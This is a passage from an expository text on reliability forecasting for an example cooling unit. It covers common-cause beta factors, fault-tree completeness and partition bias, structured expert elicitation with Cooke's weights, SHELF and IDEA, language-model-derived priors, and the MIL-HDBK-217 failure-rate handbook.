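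An engineer who doesn't know whether β is 0.05 or 0.15 can usually say whether the two pumps are in the same room. The ratings also show what the team could improve. In this example, the first two defences account for more than nine-tenths of the total. Even if perfect marks on the other six reduced their scores to zero, β would fall only to 0.047, so the team should consider using different pumps in different places before spending money on more environmental tests.

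The method still depends on judgement. The people who devised it chose the weights in discussions with engineers, then set the scores so that β would fall within an accepted range of about 0.001 to 0.30. For the cooling unit, that range corresponds to a failure probability of 0.0014 to 0.0072. The method gives a single value without a range, and changes in design and operating practice may make the scores out of date.

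Zitrou's main objection is to calculating β as a sum, because an improvement in one defence then always lowers β by the same amount, whatever the state of the others. Good written procedures should matter more when designers and operators understand a system poorly than when it is familiar, and extra analysis should help a complex, novel system more than a simple one. Zitrou therefore developed a network model in which defences can interact, related to the Bayesian networks that some analysts use instead of fault trees.

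Other industries have similar checklists. The general safety standard IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions, which give a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves. Hauge and colleagues criticise its coarse steps, since a team can separate two components without changing β. The BETAPLUS checklist in *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, a reference book, lets the assessor award partial marks for each question. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023), in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, counted 20 versions of the beta-factor model, nine based on assessing defences and nine on failure records. All 20 needed expert judgement, if only to decide which past projects were similar enough.

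Hauge and colleagues had a rare chance to compare such figures with experience. They reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, discussed the failures with operating staff, and sorted them into independent and common-cause failures. The review suggested a β of 11% to 20%. The industry's 2013 data handbook had given 5% to 7%, and figures of this kind rested mostly on expert judgement and nuclear data. The new estimates still required some judgement. For shutdown valves, 68 of 279 hidden, dangerous failures (24%) belonged to common-cause events, but Hauge and colleagues chose 12% because valves that failed together did not necessarily serve the same safety function. The share of common-cause failures also varied greatly between installations, and some had none in certain equipment groups. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that published the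 review, updated the handbook's factors in 2021 from a much larger set of records.

Applying these percentages to pumps in another industry would be rash, but they suggest that experts who have never seen the records may underestimate β by a factor of two or three. In the cooling unit, β matters more than anything the team is likely to learn about the controller.

### Where to draw the boundary and when to stop

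Someone must decide what belongs in a fault tree before anyone can calculate it. Slovic and colleagues argue that fault trees for nuclear power and other new technologies look objective but depend on "educated intuition" about the structure of the problem.

The analyst has to decide where to draw the system's boundary. The small tree above leaves out reverse flow, which stops the cooling if one pump has failed and its non-return valve is stuck open. Including reverse flow adds two minimal cut sets, each made up of a pump and its own valve. If a valve sticks open with a probability of 0.005, they contribute 2 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0002, a seventh of the original forecast. The tree could also include a power supply failure, or a technician shutting off both pumps for maintenance and forgetting to turn them back on.

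Boundaries between teams cause particular trouble because a failure in one team's equipment can damage another's. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Separate trees for the cargo compartment and the controls could each have been correct, but neither would have shown this connection.

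Engineers also have to choose the operating conditions. Suppose the pumps have a failure probability of 0.01 over 200 hours in clean water and 0.06 in gritty water. With β = 0.1, the unit's probability of failure is 0.0021 in the first case and 0.0099 in the second. Bedford and colleagues call this spread "tolerance uncertainty", the range of a quantity across all the conditions that the design allows. They caution that averaging over the range with probabilities does not always make sense, because people will choose some of the conditions. A manufacturer who forbids gritty water or supplies a filter changes the forecast without changing the pumps. Reporting both figures is more useful than reporting a weighted average that applies to no actual customer.

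The team must also decide how far down to take the tree. It could stop at "pump fails", continue to the seal, bearing and motor, or go on to the grit that scratches the seal. It can reasonably stop where it has failure records or an engineer with relevant experience, since going further would replace one informed estimate with several guesses. Some branches are worth taking deeper, because a tree that stops at "pump fails" doesn't show a reviewer that both seals came from the same batch, and the team then has to allow for that in β.

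The depth of the tree also depends on the stage of the project. Ericson (1999) advises engineers to start the tree early in the design, when changes are still cheap, and to add detail as the design develops. Ericson considers even a rough early tree useful. That seems right for the cooling unit, because the five-line version was enough to raise the question of what the pumps have in common.

A fault tree leaves out some causes, however deep it goes. Bedford and colleagues note that experts always have to "fold in" their uncertainty about circumstances that nobody has specified. Analysts often add a branch called "all other causes" to cover what the tree omits, and psychologists have tested how well people estimate that branch.

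### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed college students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". Each of the first six had detailed causes below it. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch.

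Two other groups saw pruned trees, with three of the six branches removed. The researchers told everyone in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities, so anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing share into "other". In the full tree, for example, students attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. With the first three removed, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%.

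The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Group with a pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share needed to match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

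The rest of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. Among the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people with a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. The second result is more worrying for reliability forecasts, because an incomplete tree can lower the estimate for the top event as well as distort how likely each cause seems.

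Expertise seems to have helped more than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive as lay persons". Mechanics who saw the pruned tree moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", judged against those who saw the full tree, whereas students with the same branches removed moved about 16%. The samples were small, with only 13 mechanics seeing the full tree and 16 the pruned one. Even so, the mechanics failed to notice more than half of what was missing.

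The results show that people's answers depend on the diagram, but not which diagram gave the more accurate answers, a limit that matters for engineers. The experiment compared answers only with what other people said when they saw the full tree, not with garage records. A long list of unusual faults may make people overestimate how likely those faults are.

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the layout without removing anything. Adding detail made little difference, but people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. A team could do this by accident. If the mechanical engineers draw "pump leaks" and "pump loses pressure" as separate branches while the electrical engineers draw one called "controller fails", the team may give the pumps too much weight.

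### The pull toward equal shares

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underrate what a tree leaves out. Missing causes may not come to mind, which psychologists call availability. The categories may be ambiguous, so that someone puts a faulty ignition wire under "battery" because there is no better place for it. Or people may find the tree credible and assume that whoever drew it included everything important.

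Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that these explanations are not enough. They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The answer therefore depends on how many possibilities the analyst lists, an effect known as partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found it in five studies, both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, who ask such questions professionally.

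Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe the judgement as a weighted combination. In a simple version, with n possibilities on the list,

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w/n,

where w is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. Take an engineer who believes that pumps cause 60% of outages and the controller 40%, with w = 0.3. Asked about two categories, the engineer gives the pumps 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57%. If the analyst splits the pumps into three failure modes, there are four categories, and the three pump shares now add up to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 64.5%. The engineer has learned nothing in between.

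Equal shares can't fully explain the result of the car experiment. The first pruned group had to combine four of the full tree's seven categories into "other", which was one of four categories in the pruned tree. By the formula, the gap would be 4/7 − 1/4, or 32 percentage points, even if people divided the failures equally among the categories. The actual gap was nearly 33 points, but the students did not divide the failures equally, since they gave the battery five times as much as mischief. Something else must have contributed, and the most likely explanation is that they didn't think of the missing causes.

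More recent evidence supports the effect but suggests it is smaller. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) is a preregistered replication of experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, using 603 Americans recruited online. The reviewers at Peer Community In list four repeated studies, and partition dependence appeared in scenarios from three of them, with weaker effects. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists the outcome as mixed. None of these experiments tested engineers on their own designs.

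The students in the car experiment divided a fixed total of 100 failures among branches, whereas an engineer building an ordinary fault tree usually gives each basic event its own probability. Because there is no total to share out, the pull toward equal shares is weaker. It returns whenever a team takes a pump's overall failure rate from a handbook and asks engineers to divide it among failure modes, or divides a reliability target among subsystems. Missing branches are a problem in either case.

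### Putting a number on "all other causes"

Suppose the cooling team adds an "all other causes" branch and the engineers, thinking the tree fairly complete, give it a probability of 0.0003. The experiments suggest that this is too low if the tree has serious gaps. However, the team can't correct it simply by multiplying it by a factor taken from the experiments. To match the full tree, the two student groups would have had to multiply "other" by 3.3 and 2.7, and the mechanics by 2.1. These factors depend on how much the researchers had removed, and a design team doesn't know how much is missing from its own tree.

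The branch's position in the tree matters as much as its probability. An unlisted cause with a probability of 0.002 that disables one pump belongs under that pump. If each pump has such a cause, its failure probability rises from 0.02 to 0.022, and with β = 0.1 the unit's total rises from 0.0033 to 0.0036. An unlisted cause of the same probability that stops the whole unit belongs directly under the top event and raises the total from 0.0033 to 0.0053. Engineers should therefore ask separately what else could disable a pump and what else could stop the unit while both pumps and the controller are working. The second question is harder and deserves more of the meeting.

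A team can also test how much the tree's layout affects its own estimates. Half the engineers get a tree with all pump failures in one branch, and the other half get one with those failures split by failure mode. If the two halves give similar totals for the pumps, the layout probably did little harm. A large difference suggests that the estimates depend on the layout, but it doesn't show which total is right. With only six engineers, the difference could easily come from the people instead. A more direct test is for the analyst to leave out a branch and see whether anyone notices. This takes little effort and would at least show how alert the team is.

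Clemen and Ulu's remedy removes the pull toward equal shares arithmetically. It suits quantities on a scale, such as the time until a pump first fails. For example, an engineer may believe that the pump has a 40% chance of failing before 5,000 hours and a 60% chance of failing before 10,000 hours, again with w = 0.3. Each question has two possible answers, yes or no, so n = 2 and the formula adds 0.15 each time. The engineer therefore states probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57. Subtracting them cancels the 0.15 and leaves 0.14 for a failure between the two times. Asked directly about that interval, the same engineer would say 0.29. The difference between 0.29 and 0.14 is w/2, so w = 0.3. Dividing 0.14 by 1 − w, or 0.7, gives the engineer's actual belief of 0.20.

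Clemen and Ulu report evidence that their method works. Real answers will be less consistent than those in this example, because people give slightly different estimates each time they are asked. The method also can't make up for an incomplete tree, because it corrects how people spread probability over the possibilities they are shown. An engineer who has never thought of the non-return valve has no belief about it for the method to recover.

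The most promising remedy comes from outside the tree. If the company kept the fault trees for its older cooling units, it can count how many of their actual outages had causes that were not in the tree. Let that share be u. If the new unit resembles the old ones in this respect,

probability of other causes = probability of listed causes × u/(1 − u).

With u = 15% and listed causes at 0.0033, the branch should have a value of about 0.0006, twice what the engineers gave it. Even 0.0006 is probably too low for a design with much new technology, because the older trees were based on more experience.

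The failure rate of whole systems can be measured without listing the causes of failure. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, including failures from causes no engineer had thought of. If a fault tree for a new dam gave a probability of 1 in 100,000, its builders would have to explain why their dam was about 300 times safer than the others. If they could not, the difference between the two figures would belong in the tree's "other" branch.

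## Obtaining probabilities from engineers

Each basic event in a fault tree needs a probability, and for a part with no failure records the analyst usually has to get it from an engineer. Bedford and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people who were asked outright for a probability did not give accurate answers. The analyst therefore has to choose the question carefully, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and decide how to combine the answers of several people.

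### Asking about things people can count

Engineers can observe failures but not a failure rate, which is a parameter in a model. Bedford and colleagues report a strong argument that analysts should ask only about observable events, then work out which distributions for the parameters fit the answers. For a new pressure sensor in the cooling unit, an analyst might ask, "If 1,000 of these sensors run for a year in clean water, and technicians replace each one as soon as it fails, how many failures will there be?" Together the sensors run for 8.76 million hours, so an answer of 175 corresponds to a rate of about 20 failures per million hours.

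Asking about 1,000 sensors is useful because luck mostly averages out, whereas the count among ten would depend heavily on it. A wide range in the engineer's answer therefore mainly reflects what the engineer doesn't know about the rate.

The question must also specify the circumstances. *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) describes a survey about Autosub3, a robotic submarine. Experts judged how likely the vehicle was to be lost near a coast after a network fault. Some pictured it grounding on a beach, where a crew could recover it, and others pictured it hitting rocks. An average of their answers would not estimate the risk in either case, so the two cases needed separate questions.

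Bockting and Bürkner (2025) explain in *elicito* that experts find questions about observable events easier to answer, but that the answers often leave the parameters poorly determined. The rule of asking about observable quantities is also weaker for questions about how one quantity depends on another. Werner and colleagues found that experts did well on these questions even when asked about quantities that nobody can observe.

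### From two answers to a distribution

Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the 1,000 sensors will have between 18 and 1,750 failures, with a 5% chance of fewer and a 5% chance of more. Dividing by 8.76 gives 5th and 95th percentiles of about 2 and 200 failures per million hours. Analysts often describe such a wide range with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows the normal bell curve. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, so

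median = √(2 × 200) = 20,
σ = ln(200/2) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.40,
mean = 20 × exp(1.40²/2) ≈ 53.

The mean failure rate is much higher than the median because the rate could turn out to be very high. The engineer's median estimate is 175 failures a year, but a buyer who orders spares for the expected number of failures needs about 467, since that number depends on the mean.

Two percentiles don't determine the shape of the distribution. The gamma distribution, which is easy to update with test data, also fits 2 and 200 if a = 0.84 and b is about 13,400 hours. Its median is then about 40 and its mean about 63. Asking the engineer for the median as well would show which curve is closer to their opinion.

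The Python package elicito finds a prior by simulation. It simulates the outcomes that a candidate prior implies, compares them with the expert's answers and adjusts the prior to reduce the difference. Bockting and Bürkner recommend repeating the process from several starting points. If the resulting priors differ and the expert finds some of them implausible, the analyst needs to ask more questions.

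Parts that wear out need a model with at least two parameters, such as a typical life and a measure of how quickly the failure rate rises with age. Engineers often know something about only one of them. For example, an engineer may know from the physics of seal wear how the failure rate will rise, but not how long the new seal will last. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2023) reviews how to combine an informative prior for one parameter with a deliberately vague one for the other.

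### When two parts share the same unknown

The fault tree for the cooling unit gave each pump a failure probability of 0.02, as though the team knew that figure exactly. Suppose instead that both pumps have the same unknown probability p, because they are the same model, and that the team describes its knowledge with a Beta(1, 49) distribution. This has a mean of 1/50, or 0.02, and carries about as much weight as seeing one failure in 50 runs. If the team knew p, the chance of losing both pumps would be p². Averaged over everything the team thinks p might be, it is

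E(p²) = (1 × 2) / (50 × 51) ≈ 0.00078.

The correct figure is nearly twice the 0.0004 that comes from multiplying 0.02 by 0.02, and using it raises the forecast for the whole unit from 0.0014 to about 0.0018. E(p²) equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the error from multiplying means grows with the team's uncertainty. For two of the new pressure sensors over a short period, the correct figure is about seven times the product of the means.

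Werner and colleagues define dependence as a property of someone's beliefs. Two quantities are dependent if learning about one would change that person's opinion of the other. The two pumps can therefore be dependent without a shared physical cause such as grit or a careless technician. If the first pump fails, the team has reason to think that this model of pump is worse than it hoped, and its probability that the second will fail rises from 0.02 to 2/51, or about 0.039. The team could reduce this dependence by testing the pumps, but not by moving them to separate rooms.

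The mistake is easy to make in software. A program that simulates the fault tree should draw one value of p in each trial and use it for both pumps. If it draws a separate value for each pump, it will return 0.0004.

### Where engineers' answers go wrong

Bedford and colleagues list several standard forms of bias. Motivational bias arises when the expert has an interest in a particular answer, as a pump's designer may. Anchoring occurs when someone starts from an earlier figure and adjusts it. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured its effect in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. The median estimate of African countries' share of United Nations membership was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. An analyst who opens an interview by reading out a handbook failure rate may influence the expert's answer in the same way.

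Availability bias makes memorable events seem more likely than they are. An engineer who spent last month dealing with a leaking seal will probably overestimate the chance of a leak. This bias may also have affected the experiments with pruned fault trees.

Researchers have measured overconfidence, or giving ranges that are too narrow, most often because they can count how many true values fall inside the stated ranges. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined 453 experts in 45 published studies. About 75% of them failed a standard test of their ranges that an accurate expert would fail only 5% of the time.

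Overconfidence that an engineer would find hard to notice can nearly double a failure forecast. If the sensor engineer's "90%" range of 2 to 200 really has only an 80% chance of containing the rate, the median remains 20 but the mean rises from 53 to about 100.

### The Sheffield framework and the IDEA protocol

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings the experts together with a facilitator. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes how a session runs. The experts first learn some probability and practise on a toy problem. They declare any vested interests and review the evidence they have. Each then privately gives a minimum and maximum, a median, and the lower and upper quartiles, which together with the median divide the range into four equally likely parts. Starting with the extremes is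 meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.

The facilitator fits a distribution to each person's answers, shows the curves to the group and asks people to explain the differences. The group then tries to agree on one distribution. Because the members may never fully agree, the SHELF facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator then tells them what their distribution implies, such as a one-in-ten chance of more than 1,000 sensor failures in the year, and they revise it if that sounds wrong.

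In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts first study the question alone and give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the truth. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss the reasons for the differences. They do not have to agree; each gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates.

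The private second round seems safer for a design team that includes a senior engineer whom nobody likes to contradict. SHELF's advantage is that the experts have seen and accepted the final distribution, whereas an average may be one that none of them would defend.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are questions from their field that the analyst knows the answers to but they don't. For the cooling team, these could be failure counts from older units that the engineers haven't seen. For each seed question, an expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values over many questions.

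The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance. Calleo gives it as

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)),

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values in interval k, pₖ is the expected share, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is

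Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

where rₖ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that interval k takes up. The average over all questions is I. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst sets the cut-off so that the combined distribution gets the highest possible score on the same seed questions.

Here are three engineers with ten seed questions, using invented results:

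| Engineer | True values in the four intervals | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance engineer | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 73% |
| Pump designer | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 27% |
| Project manager | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.6% |

The project manager gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fall outside them, so the manager's opinion gets very little weight. If the three experts put the chance of a seal leak in the first year at 30%, 10% and 2%, in the order of the table, the weighted average is about 24%, compared with 14% if they are weighted equally.

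With only ten questions, a single answer can change the score substantially. If one more true value had come out above the maintenance engineer's 95th percentile instead of just above the median, C would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that removing one seed question can change a real expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

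### Averaging opinions or treating them as data

A weighted average of distributions, called a linear pool, is simple to calculate but has some odd properties. Suppose one engineer thinks a pump and a controller each have a 10% chance of failing, another says 30% for each, and both consider the failures independent. Averaging their figures first gives 20% for each part, and so a 4% chance that both fail. Calculating each engineer's joint probability first gives 1% and 9%, which average 5%. The pooled opinion treats the failures as dependent even though neither engineer does. It is better to run the whole fault tree with each engineer's figures and then average the results.

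Alternatively, the analyst can treat each expert's answer as a measurement with an error and apply Bayes' rule. Bedford and colleagues describe a model in which an expert's answer equals the true value plus a normally distributed error. The analyst must specify each expert's bias and typical error, and how strongly the experts' errors are correlated.

The two methods respond very differently to disagreement. Suppose one engineer's best estimate for the sensor is 10 failures per million hours and another's is 40, and each has a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. If the analyst has no strong prior opinion, the 90% ranges are:

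| Method | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool with equal weights | 20 | 3 to 147 |
| Answers as data, independent errors | 20 | 6 to 64 |
| Answers as data, errors with a correlation of 0.8 | 20 | 4 to 95 |

The pooled range widens when the engineers disagree. With the Bayesian model, the range depends only on the errors the analyst assumed, so it would be just as narrow if the engineers had said 1 and 400. Two colleagues who trained together and read the same handbook probably make similar mistakes, but the analyst has little basis for choosing a correlation of 0.8 over 0.4. Bedford and colleagues object that an analyst could hardly specify these errors without knowing more about the subject than the experts do. For most design teams, the pool seems easier to defend.

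### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

In early comparisons, Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons used Cooke's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights.

A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecast. Colson and Cooke review several such tests. Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage in a later analysis of 40. Cooke argues that leaving out single questions biases the test against performance weights, because dropping a question that an expert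 answered badly raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that question.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the questions. They used 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions, and tried every possible split of that size. Performance weights had a higher average score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. The higher scores came from narrower distributions, which were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, though their statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters as high. A team deciding how large a safety margin to leave might reasonably prefer the wider distribution.

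The test is also limited because, with ten seed questions, each split leaves only two for scoring, and none of the ten is the question the study set out to answer. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe a long dispute about this second point. Bolger and Rowe argue that someone can do well on seed questions through skill with probabilities while knowing less about the actual problem than a colleague. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward good calibration, and sees no reason why it should not carry over to the real questions. According to Williams and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe also calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

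Seed questions may also contain less information than they seem to. The calibration score assumes that the answers are independent, but a hot summer that damaged every pump in the company's records would surprise all the engineers on many questions at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test based on the score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although that estimate depends on how the analyst models the dependence.

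Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions, then tested the combined forecasts on new questions. Weights proportional to C × I, with no cut-off, reduced the error score by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Adding the optimised cut-off removed most or all of this gain, because nearly all the weight then went to one or two experts. Although the experts were simulated, the result suggests that a small team should leave out the cut-off.

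Few studies have compared Cooke's method with group discussion. Williams and colleagues tried SHELF, which uses group discussion, alongside Cooke's method and equal weights in one elicitation for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but results from one medical panel are not enough to show which method suits engineers.

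Asking experts for ranges may matter more than choosing how to weight their answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used answers from 530 experts to 580 questions. Averaging the experts' distributions and taking the median of the result gave a 46% improvement over averaging their medians, and performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, explains that single-number estimates average badly because a few are wrong by an enormous factor. Adding more experts can therefore make the average worse, but it helps when the experts give distributions.

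### Engineers' estimates against a real vehicle

Few of these seed questions concerned machine failures, and direct checks of experts' risk estimates are rare. Rae and Alexander cite Rowe and Wright's review of studies that compared experts with lay people. None of those studies showed whether the experts' estimates were accurate.

Brito and Chang had a rare chance to make such a check. In June 2012, five experts from oceanographic centres in the United States, France and Britain assessed Nereid Under Ice, a robotic submarine with no operating history. Each had more than ten years of experience. They gave a lower bound, a median and an upper bound for the probability of each of 113 failure modes on a 20-hour mission. Brito and Chang divided the answers into an optimistic and a pessimistic group, averaged the answers within each group and calculated a fault tree for each.

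The groups disagreed widely. The optimists put the probability of a thruster failure between 0.0002 and 0.0045, while the pessimists put it between 0.03 and 0.3. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one group was overconfident. For the loss of the vehicle on a five-hour mission, the optimists' median forecast was 0.18 and the pessimists' was 0.45.

The crew successfully launched and recovered the submarine on 15 of its 16 missions between 2014 and 2016. The other mission ended at once because of a software configuration error, but the submarine later dived again. It spent about 55 hours under water. The optimists' forecast rate implied about 2.2 losses in that time, and the pessimists' rate implied about 6.6. The chance of no losses was about 11% under the optimistic forecast and 0.1% under the pessimistic one.

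Brito and Chang nevertheless conclude that the pessimists were more reliable. Their statistical test is unsound because it uses 6 as the observed number of successes, when the vehicle had succeeded 15 times. They got 6 by multiplying 16 missions by the probability of exactly 15 successes. The raw record favours the optimists, but it doesn't show that either group was wrong about long journeys under ice, because several of the missions were short trials of launching and recovering the vehicle.

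The forecasts may be high because small errors accumulate in a large tree. If any of 113 independent failure modes can cause a loss and each has a probability of 0.001, the total probability of a loss is 11%. At 0.005 each, it is 43%. Few people can reliably tell a 1-in-1,000 event from a 1-in-200 one, which is another reason to check a tree's total against the record of similar systems.

Rae and Alexander conclude that experts plausibly deserve special trust only where they understand the local causes well. This is a reason to ask a mechanical engineer how grit wears a seal rather than how likely the whole unit is to fail. They also found that good elicitation and combining several people's judgements help, but found no evidence that neural networks or other complicated ways of processing the answers do better than simple ones.

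### Priors from language models

A language model can suggest a prior in seconds, and several groups have built tools for this. *LLM-Prior* (2025) proposes turning documents into probability distributions and combining those from several sources into a group prior. *Distribird* (2026) uses several cooperating models to search the scientific literature, then weights each source by relevance and fits a distribution. It also reports its confidence and flags questions outside its scope. It records where the figures came from, so a reviewer can check whether a failure rate came from a similar sensor or from something quite different.

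Someone still has to decide how much the model's answer should count. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) converts the answer into imaginary observations. If the model gives a failure probability q and the team then sees c failures in n runs, the estimate is

(αq + c) / (α + n),

where α is the number of imaginary runs. With q = 0.02 and α = 50, this is the same as the Beta(1, 49) prior for the pumps. One failure in ten real runs then raises the estimate to 0.033. With α = 5, the same failure raises it to 0.073. The formula doesn't tell the team which α to use.

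The published tests provide little evidence about machinery. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) compares suggestions from three language models with data, including data on cement strength, and warns against relying on such models alone. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) is the closest to reliability work. It studies glioblastoma, a brain tumour, but the statistics of survival times also apply to the time until a pump fails.

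A team could score language models on seed questions, as it does engineers. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of models. Weighting the models equally was competitive when all of them were good, and Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable. For a reliability forecast, the seed questions should come from unpublished maintenance records, since a model may have seen the answers to public ones in training. As with lists of failure modes, the engineers should give their own answers before they see the model's. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they learned from much of the same text and may share the same errors.

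## Using failure data from older systems

Most new designs reuse some existing parts, so engineers seldom have to rely on judgement for every number. Bedford and colleagues report that the first figures often come from an unstructured search through old records for a "ball park" value. Some of these records are the organisation's own and describe its earlier products. Others come from industry databases, usually one per sector, which combine operating data from many owners and sites.

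An organisation's own records let engineers connect a failure with the design decision behind it, but they have gaps. A maker of consumer goods may hear little about failures after the warranty expires, just when parts begin to wear out. *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024) describes two other problems with failure data. Some suppliers publish only the last few years of data, which hides early failures, and a record for a whole unit may not show which circuit card failed.

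### MIL-HDBK-217

For electronics, the best-known industry source is MIL-HDBK-217, the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991). For a typical part, the engineer looks up a base failure rate λ_b, which depends on temperature and electrical load, and multiplies it by factors for the environment (π_E), the quality of the part (π_Q) and sometimes other conditions:

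λ = λ_b × π_E × π_Q × …

Microchips have a slightly longer formula, with one term for the chip and another for its package:

λ = (C₁π_T + C₂π_E) × π_Q × π_L.

C₁ depends on the complexity of the chip and C₂ on the package. π_T is a temperature factor, and π_L is higher for a type of chip that has only just gone into production. One of the handbook's examples is a timing chip with 1,000 transistors in an aircraft's cargo compartment, whose failure rate is

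(0.020 × 0.29 + 0.011 × 4.0) × 3.1 × 1 ≈ 0.15 failures per million hours.

In a laboratory, π_E falls from 4.0 to 0.5, which lowers the rate to 0.035. In the aircraft, if the part's quality testing is unknown, π_Q rises from 3.1 to 10, which raises the rate to 0.50. To get the rate for a whole circuit board, such as the one in the cooling unit's controller, the engineer adds up the rates for the parts, the board and the connectors. Early in a design, the engineer can use a simpler "parts count" method, which needs only the environment and the number and quality of the parts.

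Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, explain that analysts obtained the factors by fitting a regression formula to field failure records. Such a formula can give very inaccurate predictions outside the range of its data. When analysts extended the model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted a mean time between failures of 13 seconds.

Bedford and colleagues object that the handbook states its numbers too precisely, because the factors leave out many influences on reliability. They cite the analyst Joseph Fragola, who thought the data were perfectly usable if engineers put uncertainty bands around them. Peter and colleagues would abandon the method. They argue that real failure rates vary with time, that the handbook leaves out how parts fail, and that many failures of modern systems come from design, manufacturing or software rather than from parts. They also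 review case studies in which the predictions were inaccurate. They prefer "physics of failure" models, which calculate how heat, vibration and other stresses damage a part, though they accept that combining such models for a complex system is difficult.

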